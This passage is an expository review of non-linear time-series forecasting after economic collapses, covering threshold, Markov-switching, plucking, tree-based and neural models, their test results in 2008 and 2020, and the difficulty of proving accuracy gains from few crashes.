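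The exponential version, ESTAR, uses the squared distance from $c$, so large deviations of the same size have the same effect in either direction. It can describe a series that returns slowly from any extreme, but it can't treat a collapse differently from a boom of the same size. *Smooth Transition Autoregressive Models* (van Dijk, Teräsvirta and Franses, 2002) surveys extensions with more than two regimes and with properties that change over time.

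The weight can also depend on the latest change in the series. Skalin and Teräsvirta use this to imitate unemployment, with the equation

$$\Delta y_t = -0.01\,y_{t-1} + (0.32 - 0.20\,y_{t-1})\,G(\Delta y_{t-1}) + u_t$$

and a nearly abrupt transition at a rise of 0.05. While the series is calm, $G$ is close to 0 and the series drifts towards zero by 1% per period. A rise of more than 0.05 moves $G$ close to 1, and the series then heads for a level of about 1.5, closing 21% of the gap each period. Without further shocks, it climbs to about 1.35 in nine periods. By then the rises have become too small to keep $G$ near 1, so the slow drift resumes and needs almost 70 periods to halve the level.

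In this model a modest shock can set off a large rise, which no linear model can produce. It suits recessions, where unemployment builds up over several quarters. Air travel in 2020 collapsed almost at once, so a model of the fall would have added little.

Their West German model has the same structure, but the change over four quarters determines the regime. Its typical in-sample error was 19% smaller than a linear model's, and most of the improvement came while unemployment was rising. It fitted hardly any better than the linear model during the slow declines.

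To forecast more than a few periods ahead from a non-linear model, the forecaster has to simulate many possible paths and average them, and the result depends on the assumed size of the shocks. Potter gives the example of a series whose average is 1 if it was positive four periods earlier and −1 if it was negative, with random shocks of typical size 1. If the forecast for next period is 1, there is still a 16% chance that next period's value will be negative, so the correct forecast for four periods after that is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Treating next period's value as certain to be positive would wrongly give a forecast of 1.

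Teräsvirta (2006), in *Forecasting economic variables with nonlinear models*, advises testing for linearity before estimating any of these models, since many of them contain a linear model as a special case. Testing is difficult because the threshold has no meaning if the series is linear, so the analyst can search for the one that makes non-linearity look best. In Potter's example with three observations, the best threshold cuts the sum of squared errors from 7.62 to 1.62, and the others hardly reduce it. The effect is significant in a test based on the best threshold, even after allowing for the search, but not in a test that averages over the possible thresholds.

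### Markov-switching models

In a threshold model, past values of the series determine the regime. In a Markov-switching model, the regime is a hidden state that changes at random, with fixed probabilities of staying or switching. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, surveys its use for recessions, financial panics and currency crises. Hamilton's original model of 1989 described US output growth as the sum of a two-state process and a linear autoregression. Without the autoregression, it is

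$$g_t = \alpha_{S_t} + e_t, \qquad S_t = \text{expansion or recession}$$

where $g_t$ is growth and $\alpha$ is its average in each state.

The forecaster has to infer the state. Suppose growth averages 1% a quarter in expansions and −1% in recessions, with typical shocks of 1 point. An expansion has a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 75% chance. If the economy was certainly expanding last quarter, the probability of a recession this quarter is 10% before the new figure arrives. If growth then comes in at −1%, which is about 7.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, the probability rises to 45%. The table shows how the forecast responds.

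| Growth observed after the expansion | Probability of recession | Forecast for next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| −1% once | 45% | 0.2% |
| −1% in two successive quarters | 83% | −0.3% |
| −5% once | Almost 100% | −0.5% |

The last row shows a serious limitation after an unprecedented fall. Growth of −5% leaves no doubt that a recession has begun, but the model then forecasts an ordinary recession, with averages and durations taken from earlier ones. The model detects the collapse long before its estimates adjust to how this collapse differs.

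In this simple version, output also never makes up its losses. Growth returns to 1% when the recession ends, so output stays 2 points below its earlier path for each quarter the recession lasted. This is the permanent step from the earlier examples, and it fits a slow recovery poorly.

### Bounce-back and plucking

Piger, Morley and Kim (2005), in *Nonlinearity and the permanent effects of recessions*, added a recovery phase. Leaving out the autoregressive terms, a basic form of the bounce-back model is

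$$g_t = \mu_0 + \mu_1 S_t + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{t-j} + e_t$$

where $S_t$ is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the recession quarters among the last $m$, and $\lambda$ is the extra growth that each of them brings. With $\mu_1 = -2$ and $m = 6$, one quarter of recession costs 2 points of output. If $\lambda$ is one third, growth is a third of a point higher in each of the next six quarters and output regains its old path. If $\lambda$ is one sixth, it regains half of the loss, and if $\lambda$ is zero, none.

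The model therefore uses past recessions to estimate the level at which a recovery will end, which a forecaster can't do from the first months of a single recovery. When Piger and colleagues applied their model to US output, its regimes closely matched the officially dated recessions and expansions. But in the basic form above, the rebound depends on how long the recession lasted and not on how deep it was, so the model predicts too small a rebound after a short, very deep fall. In *The possible shapes of recoveries in Markov-switching models*, Bec, Bouabdallah and Ferrara (2011) proposed a more flexible bounce-back function, with tests to choose its shape or to reject a bounce-back altogether. They applied it to US, British and French output.

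Milton Friedman's "plucking" model starts from a different picture. Output runs along a ceiling, like a string stretched along the underside of a board, and recessions occasionally pull it down. It then returns to the ceiling. A simple version, in which the ceiling $c$ is constant, is

$$y_t = c - d_t, \qquad d_t = \delta\,d_{t-1} + p_t, \qquad p_t \ge 0$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance below the ceiling and $p_t$ is the size of the pluck at time $t$, which is usually zero. With a ceiling of 100, a $\delta$ of 0.9 and one pluck of 60, the model produces the example series.

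The plucking model differs from an ordinary AR(1) mainly in where the recovery ends. Suppose a pluck of 60 occurs once every ten years on average. The long-run average of the series is then 95, because the gaps after each fall add up to 600 points over 120 months, an average of 5 per month. A linear model estimated on a long record forecasts a return to 95, while the plucking model forecasts a return to the ceiling of 100 unless another pluck occurs. Small everyday shocks around the ceiling would make this difference harder to see, and a ceiling that moves over time would also have to be estimated.

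Dupraz and colleagues offer an economic reason for plucking. Wages rise easily but seldom fall, so positive shocks mostly raise wages and negative shocks mostly raise unemployment. Laid-off workers then often pass through several short-lived jobs before finding a stable one, which slows the recovery. In their model, removing all economy-wide shocks lowers average unemployment from 5.7% to 3.8%. They also find no support for the rival idea that problems build up during long expansions and lead to deeper recessions.

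Their mechanism gives little guidance on travel in 2020, when the speed of recovery depended on border rules, airline capacity and fear of infection. A plucking equation could still fit the path of arrivals closely, because it requires only a fall and a gradual return.

### Regression trees and random forests

All the models so far require the analyst to choose what determines the regime, but a regression tree selects it from the data. It splits the past observations into two groups, for example months that follow a value below 70 and months that follow a higher one, using the split that most reduces the squared errors. It then splits each group again. The final groups are called leaves, and an ordinary tree forecasts the average outcome in the leaf to which the latest observation belongs.

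A single tree can change a great deal when a few observations change. A random forest therefore averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, with a random subset of the predictors available at each split. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) uses forests of 500 trees, with a third of the predictors available at each split and at least three observations in each leaf.

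A random forest's forecast is an average of values in its training data, so it can't lie outside their range. If the calm months all lay between 95 and 105, a forest trained on them can't forecast less than 95, even when the latest value is 40. A plain AR(1) with a persistence of 0.5 would forecast 70. Boosted trees, each grown to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, have the same limit in the version that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use. They note that the limit could also be seen as a safeguard against absurd forecasts.

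A forest trained on monthly changes could forecast a new low in the level, but it still could not forecast a monthly fall or rebound larger than any in the record.

The recovery causes a different problem, even though its values lie within the range. In month 2, the record contains two outcomes that followed a very low value, 46 (after 40) and 51.4 (after 46). A leaf with just these two outcomes forecasts their average, 48.7, for month 3, when the actual value is 56.3. The series already stands at 51.4, so the leaf forecasts a fall in the middle of a recovery. If the leaf must have three observations, it also has to include a calm month, whose outcome of 100 raises the forecast to 65.8.

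### A linear model in each leaf

Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, addresses this by fitting a small linear regression in each leaf instead of an average. The model, called the macroeconomic random forest, is

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + e_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

where $X_t$ holds a few variables, such as past values of the series, and $S_t$ holds a much larger set that decides the coefficients. The forest $\mathcal{F}$ forecasts the coefficients, and the linear equation turns them into a forecast of the series.

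In the leaf with two observations, a straight line through the pairs (40, 46) and (46, 51.4) has a slope of 0.9 and a constant of 10. From 51.4, it forecasts 56.3, which is exactly right because the data contain no noise. The line can also continue below 40 or above 105, so the range of past values no longer limits the forecast. The actual method is less sensitive to two observations because it pulls the coefficients towards preset values, gives some weight to neighbouring months and averages many trees.

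A linear part also makes better use of short records. An AR(1) describes a straight-line relationship between one month and the next with a single slope, whereas an ordinary tree has to approximate it with many small steps. Each step uses up observations, leaving fewer for finding real changes in behaviour.

Many of the earlier models are special cases. A split on the date is a structural break, and a split on an earlier value of the series is a threshold. Goulet Coulombe gives the example of inflation in a country that adopts an inflation target. The first split is on the date of the new policy. Inflation follows a single autoregression after that date, but the earlier data are split again by whether output was above or below normal. An analyst who fits only a break model or only a threshold model to such data will tend to find the feature that model assumes.

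However, a tree's split is still a threshold. If the tree separates low months from calm ones at 70, the example series returns to the calm regime in month 7, and the tree forecasts a fast recovery from then on. Averaging over many trees with different splits makes this switch less abrupt, but there are still no data between the collapse and the calm years.

### Recurrent networks

A neural network builds its forecast from layers of simple non-linear functions whose weights it learns from the data. A recurrent network reads a series one observation at a time and carries a memory forward. The most common kind in forecasting is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each of its memory cells follows

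$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the content of the memory, $\tilde c_t$ is the new information and $h_t$ is the cell's output. The three "gates" $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1. They control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. Each gate depends on the latest observation and on the previous outputs.

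If the gates were fixed at $f = 0.7$ and $i = 0.3$, and the new information were the latest observation, the memory would be exponential smoothing with a fraction of 0.3. An LSTM can change these fractions with the data, so it could drop most of the old level at once after a collapse and then adapt slowly during the recovery.

The network can learn that rule only if its training data contain collapses. An LSTM with one input and 32 memory cells has more than 4,300 weights, while 20 years of monthly data contain 240 observations. Training usually cuts the record into overlapping windows, such as 12 months of inputs followed by the month to forecast. A single crash month can then appear in the inputs of 12 windows, but the network still has only one crash to learn from. If the record ends before the first collapse, the network has no example, and its response to a value of 40 depends on weights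 fitted to values near 100.

More frequent data don't solve this. Bi and coauthors, cited by Guan and colleagues, used LSTMs to forecast daily arrivals at two Chinese tourist attractions. A network can learn a lot about weekends, holidays and seasons from daily records, but a year of them contains no more collapses than a year of monthly figures.

An LSTM's structure also makes extreme values hard to forecast. Each cell's output lies between −1 and 1, so with the usual linear final layer the forecast can't go beyond a limit set by the weights. The neural networks in Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' comparison are simpler feed-forward networks, which have no memory. They can extrapolate beyond the range of past data, but those forecasts aren't necessarily accurate.

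### How much can a few crashes teach?

The main objection to all these methods is that they estimate the parameters that matter most after a collapse from very few episodes. Dupraz and colleagues had more than 70 years of monthly US data, but those years contain only ten complete rises and falls in unemployment. Many travel series begin much later and contain one deep fall or none.

Estimates from so few episodes can be fragile. *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model* re-examined the 1989 estimates for US output and found two other sets of parameters that fitted the data better, but neither corresponded to recessions and expansions. With a longer sample, the original solution disappeared. A model with three regimes was more robust, particularly when each regime had to last more than one quarter.

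More months of data from the same crash can show precisely how fast that recovery was, but not how much recoveries differ. Suppose a record contains three collapses to 40, followed by recoveries with persistence of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Twelve months after the fall, the series stood at 95.9, 83.1 and 67.6. A forecaster facing a fourth collapse would still have a range of almost 30 points for the same month, however accurately each of the three speeds is known.

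Pooling many series can give a better estimate of the average persistence of recoveries. If persistence varies from crash to crash with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single crash estimates the average with an error of about 0.05, and 16 unrelated crashes reduce the error to about 0.0125. The next recovery will still differ from the average in its persistence by about 0.05.

The crashes also have to be separate events. If $n$ series have an average correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information on a common average as

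$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty series with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2. Dupraz and colleagues cite state-level research that confirms the plucking pattern in unemployment, but US states share most of their recessions. Pooling is more informative for travel series whose falls had local causes and came at different times, such as a hurricane in one destination and a political crisis in another. The 2020 collapse hit nearly every destination at once.

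Goulet Coulombe responds by using many predictors. If a relationship changes because an economy becomes more open to trade, a model that includes trade can estimate the change from all the years in which trade varied, instead of treating it as an unexplained break. The macroeconomic random forest looks for such variables first and splits on the date only if that works better. In its equation for US unemployment, the influence of forward-looking variables, such as interest-rate spreads and housing starts, nearly doubles before every recession. The model estimates this pattern from ordinary years as well as recessions.

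A predictor can help a forest or network only if it varied in earlier episodes. An indicator of border closures would have explained Australian arrivals in 2020 better than any interest rate. But the border had never closed in the earlier data, so the indicator was zero in every month and no forest or network could have estimated its effect.

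## Did non-linear models forecast economic series better in 2008 and 2020?

Economists had compared the forecasts of non-linear and linear models for many years before 2008, with mixed results. The crises of 2008 and 2020 were a much harder test.

### The record before 2008

Stock and Watson (1999) used more than 200 US series and found that logistic smooth transition models rarely improved on an AR model. Non-linear methods had more success with wages, employment and exchange rates, especially at longer horizons. Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005) got a more favourable result for smooth transition models with monthly series from the G7 economies.

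Ferrara, Marcellino and Mogliani (2012), in *Macroeconomic forecasting during the Great Recession*, review these and other early comparisons and find no consensus. Threshold models improved forecasts of US GDP in one study but did no better than a random walk for exchange rates in another. Several studies found that Markov-switching models forecast worse than linear ones. Marcellino (2005) tested almost 500 euro-area series and found that non-linear models did not beat linear ones on average, but did for some series.

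Averaging forecast errors over all dates could hide an advantage of non-linear models in recessions. Montgomery, Zarnowitz, Tsay and Tiao (1998) therefore scored forecasts of US unemployment separately in contractions and expansions. A threshold model was more accurate than the linear model in contractions and less accurate in expansions, so the two were about equal overall. A forecaster could benefit from this only by recognising early that a contraction had begun.

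### The Great Recession in 19 countries

Ferrara and colleagues then examined whether non-linear models did better in the 2008 recession. They collected quarterly data on 23 variables, including GDP, unemployment, prices and share indices, for 19 countries. Some countries lacked data on some variables, which left 383 series, most starting in 1970.

For each series they compared an AR model with five alternatives: a threshold model, two kinds of smooth transition model, a Markov-switching model, and an AR model whose coefficients drift over time. They chose the form of each model, including its lags and transition variables, using data up to the end of 2003, so the crisis did not influence these choices. They then re-estimated the coefficients every quarter and made forecasts one and four quarters ahead until the end of 2009.

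The table shows the root mean square error of each of the five alternatives divided by that of the AR. Values above 1 mean that the AR was more accurate.

| | One quarter ahead, 2004–2006 | One quarter ahead, 2007–2009 | Four quarters ahead, 2004–2006 | Four quarters ahead, 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error | 1.049 | 1.041 | 1.052 | 1.024 |
| Median relative error | 1.007 | 1.011 | 1.013 | 1.007 |
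| Share of cases where the alternative beat the AR | 44% | 43% | 43% | 42% |
| Significant wins over the AR per 100 significant losses | 84 | 64 | 94 | 63 |

The alternatives lost to linear models slightly more often than they beat them, and they had fewer significant wins for each significant loss in the recession than in the calm years. For individual series, their relative errors one quarter ahead ranged from 0.38 to 2.53 in 2007–2009. They improved forecasts of interest rates and prices, and forecasts for Japan, more consistently than others.

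These averages slightly overstate how well the alternatives performed. Ferrara and colleagues left out the 5% of cases with the largest relative errors so that a few explosive forecasts would not dominate the results. In every excluded case, the alternative had done much worse than the AR.

The estimation method also limited how well the threshold model could capture deep recessions. It restricted the threshold to between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past values, so that each regime had enough observations. With 135 quarters of data, the lower regime therefore had at least 13, most of them ordinary slowdowns. When output fell further than at any earlier point in the record, the model applied coefficients estimated largely from much milder episodes.

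The autoregression with drifting coefficients did best of the five. Before the crisis, it beat the AR in about 60% of cases when forecasting one quarter ahead. But its coefficients change with time, not with the level of the series, so it is closer to a linear model that gives more weight to recent data. Its success is therefore better evidence that adapting to breaks improves forecasts than that non-linearity does.

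The AR had only a weak form of break adjustment. Ferrara and colleagues estimated it on a rolling window, but for a series starting in 1970 the window was more than 30 years long, so moving it forward by a quarter changed little. They didn't use intercept corrections. In the tests on UK GDP in the same recession, such a correction cut an autoregression's one-quarter-ahead error by 31% to 40%. In Ferrara and colleagues' comparison, the median difference between the AR and the alternatives was about 1%.

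In the published version of the study, Marcellino, Ferrara and Mogliani (2015) report that non-linear models improved accuracy in almost 40–45% of cases, usually slightly. They conclude that the recession looks more like a sequence of unusually large shocks than an increase in non-linearity. A linear model can describe such a sequence, so their conclusion is consistent with the weak results for non-linear models.

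### Twelve British indicators in 2020

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for the pandemic. They forecast 12 monthly UK indicators one, two and three months ahead, starting in January 2008 and ending between September and November 2020. The models could use 112 UK and 19 US series, with data starting in 1998.

The benchmark was an AR with up to six lags, which they re-estimated every month on all the data since 1998. It had no dummies, intercept correction or discounting of old data. They compared it with 19 other models:

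- a naive forecast of no change;
- linear regressions with many predictors, such as ridge and lasso, which shrink the coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting;
- random forests, boosted trees, kernel regressions and small neural networks;
- four macroeconomic random forests, which fit a linear equation in each leaf. Two used only past values of the series in that equation, and two added factors that summarise the movements of the other indicators.

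The neural networks had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 units. They are several generations old, so their results don't show what later networks can do.

The table shows the mean squared errors of one-month-ahead forecasts, relative to the AR, for six of the indicators in 2011–2020. The last column gives the range across the four macroeconomic random forests.

| Indicator | Naive | Ridge | Random forest | Neural network | Macroeconomic random forests |
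|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.05 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Employment | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.95–1.02 |
| Industrial production | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.24–1.55 |
| Machinery output | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.80–2.90 |
| Retail trade | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.03–2.21 |
| Mortgage approvals for house purchase | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67–0.92 |

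Non-linear models had their best result on hours worked, where the macroeconomic random forests cut the AR's squared error by 22% to 31%, or its typical error by 12% to 17%. All the other models did worse than the AR. Squared errors were 1.05 to 1.58 times the AR's for the other non-linear models and 1.27 to 1.90 times for the other linear models.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues present the figures for hours as pandemic results. But their pandemic figures for hours, employment and four other indicators are identical to those for 2011–2020, so one set is probably a copying error. This makes little difference for hours. If the figures are really for 2011–2020, the four forests' ratios for 2020 alone must have been even lower than 0.69 to 0.78. This is because the forests were slightly worse than the AR in 2011–2019, with ratios of 1.03 to 1.06, and the ratio for the whole period is an average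 of the ratios for its parts, weighted by the AR's total squared error in each part.

The same forests did badly for industrial production, machinery output and retail trade, which also fell sharply and rebounded. The naive forecast beat the AR by 17% to 33% for these three indicators, so the AR was a weak benchmark. An ordinary random forest also beat the AR for retail trade but did worse than the naive forecast.

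### Why hours worked was different

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues give two reasons for the result for hours. The macroeconomic random forests could forecast values outside the range of the earlier data, unlike ordinary forests and boosted trees, and they reacted to the first fall faster than the AR did. The neural networks could also extrapolate, but they had no explicit linear part and failed to carry the shock forward.

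Averaging probably helped too. The Office for National Statistics publishes monthly figures for hours as three-month averages, which spread a sudden fall over three successive figures. If hours drop from 100 to 70 in one month and stay there, the published figures are 90, 80 and 70. After the first fall of 10, a model that forecasts another fall of about the same size will be right twice. Industrial production figures are not averaged this way, and production began to rebound in May 2020, when such a model would have forecast a further fall.

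The advantage disappears at longer horizons, as the relative squared errors for hours in 2011–2020 show.

| Model | One month | Two months | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Ridge | 1.71 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Neural network | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Macroeconomic random forest, two lags | 0.78 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| Macroeconomic random forest, six lags | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
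| Macroeconomic random forest, two factors | 0.72 | 0.98 | 4.70 |
| Macroeconomic random forest, four factors | 0.69 | 1.03 | 2.58 |

Three months ahead, the naive forecast was the most accurate of these, and all four macroeconomic random forests were less accurate than the AR. The forest with two factors had almost five times the AR's squared error. The forests were therefore useful for following a fall already under way, but not for predicting hours three months ahead.

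The test also ends too early to cover a slow recovery. The pandemic part has nine months of data for the labour market, ten for retail trade and eleven for the other indicators, which covers only the fall and the first rebound. The example series is still 23 points below its old level in month 9.

### Employment and housing costs

Employment was difficult to forecast for the opposite reason: it barely fell under the furlough scheme. Linear models with many predictors were fitted to earlier data, in which employment fell when activity did, so they forecast a collapse that did not happen. The AR was the only linear model that beat a forecast of no change in 2020.

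The macroeconomic random forests with factors beat the AR by 4% to 5% one month ahead over 2011–2020. In their equation for employment, employment becomes more persistent in recessions and its immediate response to general activity weakens. This suited 2020, when employment fell slowly and far less than output. At two and three months, an ordinary random forest that also used moving averages of the predictors did better, with squared errors 12% and 18% below the AR's. It also improved unemployment forecasts at all three horizons.

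Cardt, a method from Castle and colleagues that adapts quickly to recent data, also avoided forecasting a large rise in British unemployment that spring. A random forest therefore wasn't necessary to avoid that mistake, and the comparison by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues doesn't include a fast-adapting method like Cardt.

Their results for the housing component of the retail price index are much more extreme. For this indicator the separate pandemic figures are genuine.

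| Model | Relative squared error one month ahead, 2020 | Relative squared error three months ahead, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Ridge | 58.9 | 186.0 |
| Random forest | 9.8 | 18.0 |
| Neural network | 8.1 | 136.1 |
| Macroeconomic random forest, two lags | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Macroeconomic random forest, six lags | 0.54 | 7.9 |
| Macroeconomic random forest, two factors | 105.6 | 898.1 |
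| Macroeconomic random forest, four factors | 44.6 | 386.1 |

The best and worst models are both macroeconomic random forests. The data contained only one earlier recession, in 2008–09, when activity and housing costs fell together. Models that used general activity as a predictor therefore forecast another joint fall in 2020, which didn't happen. The AR model didn't use activity and had very small errors, which is why the ratios are so large.

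An economist could have seen that the earlier pattern might not repeat. The index includes mortgage interest, and the Bank of England cut its main rate from 5% to 0.5% in 2008–09. In 2020 the rate was already 0.75%, so it could fall very little. A model trained on one recession could not separate the effect of falling activity from that of falling interest rates.

The two forests that used only past values in their linear equations avoided this error and beat the AR one month ahead. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that the six-lag version kept persistence at about 0.75 but let the long-run mean change permanently after 2008. The AR did not allow for this location shift because it used a single mean for all the data since 1998.

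The six-lag forest's advantage was larger in the calm years of 2011–2019, when its squared error was 71% below the AR's one month ahead and 54% below at two and three months. An AR estimated only on data since 2009, or one with a step dummy, would have allowed for the same shift. The comparison included neither, so it shows that adjusting for the break helped, but not that a forest was needed.

### Would a forecaster have chosen the right model?

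Picking the best of 20 models is much easier after the event than beforehand. At the end of 2019, the obvious choice would have been the model with the best record so far. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues identify that model for four indicators, and the table compares the relative squared error of its one-month-ahead forecasts before and during the pandemic.

| Indicator | Best model in 2008–2019 | 2008–2019 | 2020 |
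|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Ridge with moving averages | 0.94 | Above 1.21 |
| Hours worked | Neural network | 0.90 | At least 1.05 |
| Housing component of retail prices | Lasso with moving averages | 0.32 | 17.4 |
| Manufacturers' prices | Elastic net (a mix of ridge and lasso) | 0.95 | 1.03 |

The first two figures for 2020 are lower limits, because the published ratios cover 2011–2020. All four models had beaten the AR before the pandemic but lost to it in 2020. For manufacturers' prices, the best model in 2020 was a random forest with moving averages, whose squared error was 45% lower than the AR's. Before 2020 its squared error had been 14% higher, so a forecaster relying on past accuracy would have rejected it.

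The model may have succeeded in 2020 because it relied mainly on the average change in oil prices over six months, while the ordinary random forest relied more on the latest month's change. Oil prices swung violently in 2020, and manufacturers pass on lasting changes more readily than temporary ones. A forecaster could have made this argument for the averages in advance, but earlier forecast errors did not support it.

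### Trees inside vector autoregressions

Other researchers have combined vector autoregressions (VARs) with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). Each equation in the resulting BART-VAR models adds together the contributions of many small trees instead of using a fixed weighted sum.

A tree can isolate an extreme month in its own leaf, much as a dummy variable does in a linear VAR. Unlike the dummy, the leaf also applies to later months with similar values, so the model can use the earlier episode to forecast what follows them. If there has been only one such month, that forecast is based on a single outcome.

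Huber and coauthors (2020) applied this approach to the largest euro-area economies, using monthly indicators to estimate quarterly output before its release. They reported substantial improvements over a linear VAR that used the same mix of monthly and quarterly data. Clark and coauthors (2021) compared several versions of the approach with large linear VARs on US data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues summarise those results as frequent but limited gains.

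The linear VARs in the US comparison allowed for changing volatility. Unlike an intercept correction, allowing for changing volatility doesn't change the level to which the forecasts return.

### How much can one crash prove?

Researchers usually test a difference in accuracy with a method that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. For each date it takes the difference between the two models' squared errors, $d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

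$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The estimate $\hat\sigma_d$ should allow for correlation between nearby dates.

A single crash is rarely enough to make a difference in forecast accuracy statistically significant. Suppose a test covers 100 months, and two models are equally accurate in every month except the crash, when the second is more accurate. The test statistic is the average difference between their forecast errors divided by its standard error. A larger gap in the crash month raises both by the same proportion, so however large the gap, the statistic is exactly 1, which is too low to be significant.

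Four equally large wins at widely separated dates would give a test statistic of about 2.0, which is just significant. If the wins come in consecutive months, a standard allowance for correlation up to three months apart lowers the statistic to about 1.2. This is reasonable because four months of the same crash are weaker evidence than one month from each of four crashes. In the UK comparison, no difference for hours worked over 2008–2020 was significant, even at the 10% level.

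Evidence is even scarcer at long horizons because the forecasts overlap. Three-month-ahead forecasts made in January and February both depend on what happens in March and April, so an unexpected event in either month makes both wrong. Ferrara and colleagues had 12 quarters in their crisis period, so their forecasts four quarters ahead cover only three four-quarter periods that don't overlap.

With so few separate observations, the estimated standard error can be far too small. Ferrara and colleagues also used a related test by Giacomini and White, in which values above 3.84 are significant. For forecasts one quarter ahead in 2007–2009, about 4% of the cases were significant, roughly what chance would produce if the models were equally accurate. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the share rose to 18%, and the largest value was 341. With only 12 overlapping forecasts, a value that large probably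 reflects a bad estimate of the standard error more than a large difference in accuracy.

Testing many models also raises the chance of false positives. The UK study compared 19 rival models with the AR on 12 indicators, making 228 comparisons at each horizon. If no model differed from the AR and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 11 would seem significant on average. These false positives would tend to occur together because the models share data.

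Averages over a whole test period can also hide a change in which model is better. Over the full period, the random forest for manufacturers' prices was slightly worse than the AR, with 1.10 times its squared error. But the ratio was 1.14 in 2008–2019 and 0.55 in 2020.

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010) looks for such changes. It calculates the statistic over a moving window of $m$ forecasts:

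$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_d\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} d_j$$

The researcher plots $F_t$ over time and checks whether it ever crosses a boundary. The boundary is higher than in the ordinary test because each window adds another chance of a false positive. If the window covers 30% of the test period, the boundary is about 3 instead of 2.

The test is best at detecting changes that last for years. The UK forecasts of manufacturers' prices cover 155 months, so a 30% window contains about 46 months, of which only 11 fall in the pandemic. A much shorter window would isolate the crash, but the theory behind the boundary assumes that each window contains many forecasts. The test can show that a model's advantage was temporary, but not whether it will return in the next crash.

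### Thousands of places in one pandemic

A researcher can get far more observations by forecasting many places at once. *Nowcasting Italian Municipal Income with Nightlights* (Giannini, 2026) uses satellite measurements of lights at night to estimate taxable income in about 7,600 Italian municipalities, since the official figures appear 12 to 18 months late. Giannini trained the models on data from 2012–2019 and tested them on 2020 and 2021.

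The most accurate model overall was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler variant of the LSTM. Its median error was €1.07 million, compared with €1.30 million for a naive forecast and €1.79 million for a linear spatial model, which relates a municipality's income to its own lights and its neighbours' incomes.

The ranking was different in the year of the fall. The table shows root mean square errors, measured in standard deviations of each municipality's income in the training years.

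| Model | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GRU network | 1.70 | 1.95 |
| Linear spatial model | 1.56 | 2.90 |

The linear model was slightly better in 2020 and much worse in 2021, when incomes rebounded. Giannini sees this as evidence that linear spatial forecasts are fragile, because they stay close to the average and are accurate only when incomes also stay close to it.

The network's forecasts were also all within a narrow range, between 0.38 and 1.80 standard deviations above the municipality's average for 2012–2019, so it forecast above-average income everywhere, even in 2020. For Rome, it forecast 1.27 for 2020 and 1.70 for 2021, but the actual values were −0.49 and 2.79. It missed the fall and underestimated the rebound. The linear model's forecasts for Rome were close to zero for both years, so it underestimated the rebound by more.

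Part of the network's advantage may come from a simple upward trend. The incomes are in current euros, so they tend to rise with inflation, but none of the linear models included a time trend or a correction for the break. A linear trend with an intercept correction would have been a stronger benchmark for 2021.

Giannini's significance tests also treat the municipalities as independent, although the spatial model's estimates show strong links between neighbours. The Diebold–Mariano statistics are 4.6 for the network against the naive forecast and about 40 for the network against the spatial model, both in the network's favour. If the differences in squared error had an average correlation of 0.01 across municipalities, the 7,645 municipalities would provide only as much information as about 99 independent ones. The two statistics would then fall to about 0.5 and 4.6, so the network's advantage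 over the naive forecast would no longer be significant.

The network also estimated each year's income from that year's lights. This is useful when official figures are late, but it is easier than forecasting a recovery.

### Pre-trained time-series models

All the models discussed so far learn mainly from the series being forecast or from closely related ones. Pre-trained time-series models are large networks that a developer has already trained on a big collection of series from many fields. A forecaster gives the model the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without further training. Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, both released in 2024, are early examples.

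In principle, a large collection of series helps with the shortage of crashes because it contains many falls and recoveries, such as sales after a factory closure or visits to a website after an outage. Given the values 100, 100, 40, 46 and 51.4, the network can draw on what usually followed similar patterns. The accuracy of its forecast depends on whether those recoveries resemble the new one. A website may regain its visitors within hours, and it is impossible to tell from five values alone whether they are counts of website visits or airline passengers.

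If most of the economic collapses in the collection date from 2020, the network has learned mainly about that one episode.

Tests on past crises can also give a network an advantage over a linear model. If the network's training data run beyond 2020, its predictions from March 2020 onward aren't true forecasts, even if the researcher gives it only earlier values of the series. The network may have trained on the same series, or on others that fell and recovered at the same time. An AR model estimated on data up to March 2020 doesn't have this advantage.

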